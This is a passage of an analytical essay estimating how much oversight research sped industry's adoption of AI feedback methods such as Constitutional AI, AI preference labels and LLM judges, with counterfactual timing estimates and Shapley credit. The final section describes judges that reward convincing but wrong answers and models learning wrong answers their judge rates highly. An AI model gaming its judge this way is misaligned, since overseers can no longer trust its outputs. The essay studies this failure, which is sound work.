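Lambert describes the methods of several other open models, including Tülu 3, from the non-profit Ai2. He knows Tülu 3 first-hand, since its report lists him as first author.

- Ai2 used model-written data to teach Tülu 3 specific skills, such as maths and coding. It trained both Tülu 3 and its later model Olmo 3 with direct preference optimisation.
- For its Nemotron models, Nvidia combined human preferences from the data-labelling company Scale AI with feedback from language models.
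- Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 all learned from teacher models through newer forms of distillation. Xiaomi, like DeepSeek, used several specialist teachers.
- The start-up Cursor had its coding model, Composer 2.5, review its own attempts against a list of common bugs. When the review found one, it inserted a hint into the attempt, and the model learned to write code as if it had seen the hint.

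Cursor's method comes closest to self-critique, since the model finds faults in its own work and then learns from them. In McAleese and colleagues' terms, it is self-correction, because its purpose is to improve the model's code.

These examples show that AI feedback is common among developers of open models and that much of it is now distillation. They don't show whom each developer credits. Lambert says that Anthropic's paper "kickstarted the broader field" of RLAIF, but a textbook author has to give every method a source, and the developers may have learned this method elsewhere.

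Lambert also points out that these training recipes often don't use published research. Researchers have released several models built specifically to judge or criticise other models' answers, but few documented recipes use them, partly because the leading general-purpose models already judge well. Researchers have also proposed many extensions of Constitutional AI, but developers have documented few as clear improvements. Counting papers would therefore exaggerate how much either line of research has contributed to products.

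### Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta

The companies behind the best-known closed models disclose less. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, looked for answers to ten questions in the public documents for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. He found that companies mostly explain what they ask human annotators to do and how they use the results. They say much less about how they choose prompts, what data they discard and who the annotators are. Recent reports are less open than earlier ones, and he lists no documentation for Gemini 2.

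Anthropic has the clearest public link between an AI feedback paper and a product. Lambert says Anthropic uses Constitutional AI in its Claude models, and calls the method the earliest documented large-scale use of model-written data for RLHF. Chalkidis treats Anthropic's two 2022 papers, on RLHF and Constitutional AI, as the main documentation for the first Claude. Anthropic also published constitutions for Claude in 2023 and January 2026. But the Constitutional AI paper describes a research model, so the details of its procedure, such as drawing one of 16 principles at random, may not apply to any Claude that customers have used.

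OpenAI's rule-based rewards are better evidence of use in a product, since the company described them in its report on GPT-4. For its reasoning models, OpenAI developed "deliberative alignment", in which a model learns from reasoning that another model wrote, so people don't have to write examples. Chalkidis compares this to RLAIF because both train a model on data that a model produced to meet stated objectives. The similarity doesn't show that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic.

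The papers on RLAIF at Google and self-rewarding models at Meta show that people at both companies knew how to use AI feedback, but the papers don't show how Google trained Gemini or how Meta trained Llama.

### Influence that leaves no citation

Employees carry methods from one company to another without citing anything, and a company that hires someone who has already built an AI judge doesn't need to read a paper about it. *DeepSeek-V4* lists ten researchers and engineers among its authors who have left the team. Any of them could now be using DeepSeek's methods at a competitor, and readers of that competitor's reports would not know. The same is true of people who left OpenAI or Anthropic.

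A reference to a dataset also rarely mentions everyone whose work went into its labels. Moonshot says that it taught K2 to judge partly from public preference datasets, but doesn't name them in that passage. If they included something like UltraFeedback, K2 learned some of its standards from GPT-4, and through GPT-4 from the human feedback that OpenAI had collected.

A company can also inherit the effects of AI feedback by building on another company's model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's successor to K2, so Composer started with the behavior that Moonshot's training had produced. Moonshot used a self-critic to train K2. If it did the same for K2.5, that critic helped shape Composer 2.5, even if nobody at Cursor had read about it.

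## How much earlier industry got AI feedback because of oversight research

Citations and staff lists can show whom a company learned from, but not what it would have done otherwise. Working that out means comparing real history with one in which oversight research never happened.

The case for giving oversight researchers a lot of credit has three premises:

1. They published the methods first.
2. Companies learned the methods from them.
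3. Nobody else would have come up with the methods soon afterwards.

The third premise matters most. If another group was about to publish the same method, being first and being widely read changed little.

The answer also depends on which work we assume would not have happened without oversight research. One scenario keeps RLHF as it was but removes the 2018 oversight proposals, OpenAI's critic models, Sparrow and Constitutional AI. This is generous to oversight research, because Anthropic also wanted to save time and use fewer labels, and might have developed Constitutional AI without any concern about superhuman systems.

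| Method | Were oversight researchers first? | Did companies learn it from them? | Would nobody else have done it soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques that help human reviewers | Yes | Yes, inside OpenAI | Plausible |
| Revising answers by self-critique | Only for some versions | Partly, at Anthropic | Unlikely |
| AI preference labels | Yes | Yes, at Google and DeepSeek | Plausible for some months |
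| Written principles in training | Yes | Yes at Anthropic, unclear elsewhere | Plausible for a year or so |
| Judging chatbots | For comparing answers, but not for ranking chatbots | No sign of it | No |
| Self-instruction | No | No sign of it | No |

The argument works best for AI preference labels and written principles. It fails for judging and self-instruction, because other people came up with those methods, apparently without help from oversight research. All three premises may hold for critiques for human reviewers, but companies have described little use of such critiques in products, so there isn't much adoption that oversight research could have sped up.

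### Three papers in six days

Three teams posted papers on model-written training data within a week in December 2022: Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* on the 15th, *Unnatural Instructions* on the 19th and *Self-Instruct* on the 20th. The timing makes it look as if the field was ready for the idea and no single team mattered much.

But the teams automated different jobs. Unnatural Instructions and Self-Instruct both had a model write tasks and answers, so they are a case of simultaneous invention. If either paper had not appeared, self-instruction would have arrived at most about a day later. Anthropic had a model compare answers using written principles, which neither of the other teams did. The coincidence is good evidence that somebody was about to automate the writing of training data, but weak evidence that somebody else was about to automate preference labeling.

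Sociologists have studied simultaneous invention for about a century. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries, such as calculus, that two or more people had made independently. They argued that inventions depend heavily on what a culture already has. Once people have boats and steam engines, for example, somebody will build a steamboat.

Robert Merton went further in 1961, hypothesizing that "discoveries in science are, in principle, potential multiples" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014). On this view, a discovery with only one discoverer is the exception that needs explaining. One of Merton's explanations was that researchers abandon a project when they see that someone else has published the same work.

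Other teams could have been developing AI preference labels independently when Anthropic published its paper in December 2022. The groups that used such labels afterward, such as AlpacaFarm's developers and Google's researchers, cite Anthropic. But a team already working on the idea would probably have read the paper and either stopped or cited it, so the lack of a clearly independent version doesn't show that no one else would have developed one.

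*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested Merton's view on a larger scale. Merton had 264 cases, and the psychologist Dean Simonton later spent a decade collecting 1,434. Li and colleagues used citations to find 12,564 influential papers that had largely replaced the work they built on, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the older ones. They treated papers that replaced the same earlier work as versions of one discovery.

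Breakthroughs did come in groups, but the sizes of the groups didn't fit Merton's mathematical model. If many researchers each had a small, independent chance of making a discovery, the number who made it would follow a Poisson distribution:

$$P(k)=\frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

Here $k$ is the number of discoverers and $\mu$ is the average. With an average of two, six or more people would make the same discovery less than 2% of the time. Li and colleagues found a long tail of large groups that this formula can't explain, both in their own data and in Merton's and Simonton's. Some discoveries evidently attract far more people than others, so an average for all of science is weak evidence about whether someone else would have invented AI labelling independently.

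The older collections also contain only multiple discoveries, so they can't show how often a discovery would have had just one discoverer.

Two papers that replace the same earlier work aren't necessarily independent, either. Li and colleagues give the example of DNA, where Watson and Crick's double helix replaced an incorrect triple helix, and say that Franklin and Gosling proposed the double helix independently in the same year. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model. Publication dates alone don't show this connection, because the two papers appeared in the same issue of *Nature*.

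Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found a fault in the citation measure that Li and colleagues used. If one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, that single citation can drop the citing paper's score from the maximum to the minimum. Teams that acknowledge each other can therefore drop out of the data, which would make simultaneous discovery look rarer than it is. Kim and colleagues developed an alternative measure and found that the ten papers on which the two measures disagreed most were all part of what they call simultaneous disruptions. However, they use that term both for independent discoveries and for a single discovery split across two papers.

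This research makes it likely that somebody would have developed AI labelling eventually, but it doesn't show when, and counterfactual credit depends mostly on timing. Li and colleagues themselves say that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen.

### Whether models were good enough

A company can't benefit from a published method until models can carry it out. Lambert says models weren't reliable enough before GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If that is right, nobody could have made good use of Anthropic's idea in the first three months after it was published, and anyone who thought of it by March could have used it just as early.

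Paul Christiano says in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a post defending his work at OpenAI, that he had expected debate and similar oversight methods to start working on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. He was off by about two orders of magnitude. He finds this the most compelling argument that early RLHF research had little impact, since most follow-up work had to wait for better models anyway.

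Anthropic's results are evidence against such a late threshold for harmlessness labels. Before GPT-4 came out, its models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters, produced labels good enough to train a less harmful assistant. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, since 2020. GPT-3 may have been worse at labelling, since parameter counts are a poor guide to ability, but other developers could probably have tried harmlessness labelling well before Anthropic published. Most of them lacked the idea or a working RLHF system to use the labels in, which strengthens the case for crediting the people who had both.

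Lambert and Anthropic can both be right, because some judgements are easier than others. A model needs little knowledge to see that a polite refusal is less harmful than instructions for burglary, but it has to know tax law to pick the better of two explanations of it. GPT-3.5's labels at Tencent show the same difference. They agreed with people fairly well on open questions but no better than chance on multiple-choice ones. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold at GPT-4 for judging answers in general, and at December 2022 at the latest for judging harm.

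### A worked estimate

Suppose a company can adopt a method once two things have happened: somebody has made the idea available, at date $I$, and models have become good enough, at date $M$. The adoption date is then the later of the two, $\max(I,M)$. If oversight research changes only the date of the idea, the time gained is

$$H=\max(I_{\text{without}},M)-\max(I_{\text{with}},M)$$

If, in both histories, the idea was available before models were good enough, $H$ is zero, no matter how early oversight researchers published. The formula assumes that companies take equally long to act on a usable method in both histories, so this delay cancels out.

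The table applies this to three uses of AI feedback, with preference labels split by difficulty. The fourth column gives an early, a middle and a late date for each method because the dates are guesses.

| Method | Models good enough | Idea available with oversight research | Idea available without it | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging chatbots | March 2023 | December 2022 | March 2023, March 2023 or June 2023 | 0, 0 or 3 |
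| AI labels for general quality | March 2023 | December 2022 | June 2023, September 2023 or March 2024 | 3, 6 or 12 |
| AI labels for harmlessness | December 2022 | December 2022 | June 2023, September 2023 or March 2024 | 6, 9 or 15 |
| Written principles | December 2022 | December 2022 | June 2023, March 2024 or December 2024 | 6, 15 or 24 |

The guesses for judging are fairly reliable, because G-Eval and Vicuna both appeared in March 2023 and neither appears to have drawn on oversight research. The late guess allows for the possibility that oversight research had an undocumented influence.

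The reasoning for AI labels starts from the same month. By then, people were using GPT-4 to choose between answers, and OpenAI had published its RLHF recipe, so the only remaining step was to train a preference model on GPT-4's choices. In the middle guess, this step takes six months, which may be too long because many people were building chatbots and human labels were expensive.

Industry might have taken longer to adopt written principles, because AI labelling works without them. The early guess assumes that somebody would have quickly turned criteria like G-Eval's into a training signal. The late guess is roughly when, according to Lambert, developers started turning rubrics into rewards.

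The results for harmlessness labels and written principles depend on Anthropic's evidence that models were ready in December 2022. If no model before GPT-4 had been good enough, each of these results would fall by three months. Changing the guesses in the fourth column, which no experiment can settle, makes a much bigger difference.

The formula also gives the gain for a company that acts quickly. Anthropic adopted the method quickly because it had invented it. DeepSeek credited Constitutional AI in a report published in December 2024, by which time the idea would probably have been available even without oversight research. For companies like DeepSeek, the assumption of equal delays may be wrong and the gain may be close to zero. The estimates of 6 and 15 months therefore apply to "industry" only if that mostly means the few companies that adopted AI feedback first.

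### Dividing credit between two sufficient causes

The estimate for judging is zero months because either of two groups could have supplied the idea alone, though this seems unfair to the people who published it first.

Suppose oversight researchers and chatbot researchers could each have supplied the idea of having a model compare answers. Let $v$ be 1 if industry gets the idea and 0 if it doesn't. Then

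$$v(\text{oversight})=v(\text{chatbot})=v(\text{both})=1,\qquad v(\text{neither})=0$$

On a simple counterfactual, each group's credit is what the world would lose without it. If there had been no oversight researchers, chatbot researchers would still have supplied the idea, so oversight researchers get $1-1=0$ credit. Chatbot researchers get zero for the same reason, so nobody gets credit for the idea even though it exists.

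The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this. It imagines the groups arriving one at a time, gives each group credit for what it adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. Oversight researchers add 1 if they arrive first and 0 if they arrive second, so they get

$$\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0)=\tfrac12$$

and chatbot researchers get the other half.

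Shapley's method also works when some contributions are necessary. LLM judging needed both the idea and a good enough model. If model builders are counted as a third group, the groups can arrive in six possible orders. In each order, the credit goes to the group that supplies the last thing LLM judging needed.

| Order of arrival | Group that completes the method |
|---|---|
| Model builders, oversight researchers, chatbot researchers | Oversight researchers |
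| Model builders, chatbot researchers, oversight researchers | Chatbot researchers |
| Oversight researchers, model builders, chatbot researchers | Model builders |
| Oversight researchers, chatbot researchers, model builders | Model builders |
| Chatbot researchers, model builders, oversight researchers | Model builders |
| Chatbot researchers, oversight researchers, model builders | Model builders |

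Model builders get two-thirds of the credit, and the other two groups get one-sixth each. This fits the intuition that building GPT-4 mattered more than being the first to think of using it as a judge.

However, the shares depend on how one groups the teams. G-Eval and Vicuna came from separate teams, and either could have supplied the idea. Counting them separately raises the model builders' share to three-quarters and cuts the oversight researchers' share from one-sixth to one-twelfth, even though the history is the same. Shapley's method also doesn't account for who learned from whom, so a team could get a share even if nobody read its paper.

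Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide a prize among everyone who helped, but the simple counterfactual is the right way to calculate how much earlier industry got a method. For AI judging, that calculation still gives about zero.

### The dispute over RLHF

The estimate treats GPT-4's arrival as fixed, but OpenAI used RLHF to make GPT-4 a better assistant. Suppose that without alignment researchers' work on RLHF, a model good enough to judge chatbots would have arrived six months later. Judging would then have started in September 2023 instead of March, and alignment research would deserve six months of credit for it.

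People in AI safety have already argued about how much difference RLHF research made. Many of them thought that making AI more useful would bring dangerous systems sooner, so a large effect would mean more blame for alignment researchers rather than more credit. Both judgments depend on what would have happened without the research.

Christiano published his post in January 2023, about eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He says that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. That supports giving alignment researchers credit for starting early. But he also argues that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because imitation worked nearly as well. The more valuable RLHF became, he argues, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it. He later added a "wild"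 guess that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered its only substantial difference from GPT-3. He also doubted that anyone else would have done the same work soon. More than two years after GPT-3 came out, no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic. Habryka didn't count Anthropic as an independent case because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

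Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was an easily accessible assistant and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He expected that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman was partly motivated by safety too, so he wasn't a good example of what people outside alignment research would have done.

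Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the money than it first seemed. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he would probably agree with that. They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, while Habryka's figure was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. All these numbers are guesses, and they cover ChatGPT as a whole, not just RLHF's contribution.

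Both sides looked for real comparisons. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and called the difference between them modest. Only text-davinci-003 had been trained with reinforcement learning, but OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 on answers human reviewers had rated highly. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of reinforcement learning than of the value of human feedback.

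Habryka pointed to Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. He thought Microsoft had used the best available alternative to RLHF, which would show that the alternatives weren't good enough for a product. But his view of how Microsoft trained Sydney rested on another forum member's guess. Microsoft may simply have trained Sydney badly. Someone else in the discussion noted that Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't, even though neither had been through RLHF.

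*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the idea that others would have done the work anyway. It argues that research is not an efficient market, because few researchers work at the cutting edge and something that seems obvious to one of them may not occur to the rest. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which it says a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about for a few years before it became widely known. The example is useful for AI feedback because chain of thought is also a simple way of prompting a model and seems obvious in hindsight.

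Conjecture also argues that small gains compound, so an early push could bring dangerous AI forward significantly. Exponential growth alone doesn't have that effect. If AI capabilities doubled every year, an immediate 10% boost would bring every later milestone forward by $\log_2 1.1\approx 0.14$ years, or about 50 days. The gap in capabilities would keep growing, but the time saved would increase only if the early gain also sped up later progress, for example by attracting investment, as Habryka thought ChatGPT had done.

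### What carries over to AI feedback

The RLHF dispute depended partly on how good the alternatives were, and a company without AI labels had a very good alternative because it could keep paying people. Lambert estimates that a human label costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI label less than a cent. At those prices, the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in *Constitutional AI* would have cost roughly $180,000 to $1.8 million from people and less than $2,000 from a model. A large AI company could afford the human labels but most university groups could not, so a delay in AI labelling would have hurt small groups most. Large companies would have had slower and more expensive experiments.

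If Sharma and colleagues are right about imitation, getting AI feedback even a year later might have made little difference to chatbot builders who could train their models on GPT-4's answers.

Habryka's objection about Schulman also applies to AI feedback. OpenAI's rule-based rewards appeared in a product only three months after Anthropic's paper, but both methods came from alignment teams, so the timing is little evidence that the rest of the industry would have started using written criteria anyway. Jan Leike was among the people who worked on GPT-4's refusals, so without oversight research OpenAI might not have had those rewards either.

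Christiano mentions in the comments that his group had discussed a version of AI labelling years earlier. They thought that once models were good enough, a model's own predictions of human judgements could replace new human data. If he remembers correctly, people working on RLHF had the idea well before Anthropic published it. That makes it more likely that others doing RLHF would have thought of it too, but it doesn't show that people outside alignment research would have.

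Timing is the biggest difference between the two cases. Alignment researchers worked on RLHF for years when few companies wanted it, so they could get far ahead. Anthropic posted *Constitutional AI* 15 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, just as companies started building chatbots. Conjecture itself says there wasn't much market pressure on researchers before ChatGPT. Once that pressure existed, a cheap substitute for human labels was much less likely to go unnoticed for years. This is the main reason to prefer the early and middle guesses for AI labels to the late one.

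The $10 billion figure doesn't apply here at all. It was a guess about one extremely popular product, and nobody has linked a comparable event to AI feedback.

### Credit is not vindication

Oversight researchers could deserve credit for bringing AI feedback to industry even if they were wrong that it would help people supervise superhuman systems. To show they were right, we would need evidence that AI feedback works on tasks where people can't check the answers. But companies have mostly adopted it for tasks where people can check the answers, to avoid paying them to do so.

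The usual tests can't supply that evidence, because they measure agreement with people. For example, one judge might recognise correct proofs, while another recognises proofs people find convincing. On short proofs that people can check thoroughly, both agree with the human graders. But if 40 of 100 long proofs contain an error too subtle for the graders to find, the first judge rejects those 40 and agrees with the graders on only 60, while the second accepts all 100 and gets a perfect score.

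The second judge would also succeed commercially, at least for a while, because customers who can't find the errors won't complain about them. Widespread adoption is therefore weak evidence about whether the problem that oversight researchers set out to solve has been solved. Experiments with hidden answers, such as OpenAI's test with planted errors, are better evidence, although someone had to understand each error well enough to plant it.

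Christiano warns against assuming that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment, and thinks researchers should have to show that their work addresses important failures. He still sees value in putting simple methods into practice, because researchers can then study how they fail instead of trying to predict it. By that reasoning, industry's use of AI feedback could help oversight research even if it never proves that research right. When AI judges are used in real training, researchers can look for cases where a model has learned to give wrong answers that its judge rates highly.
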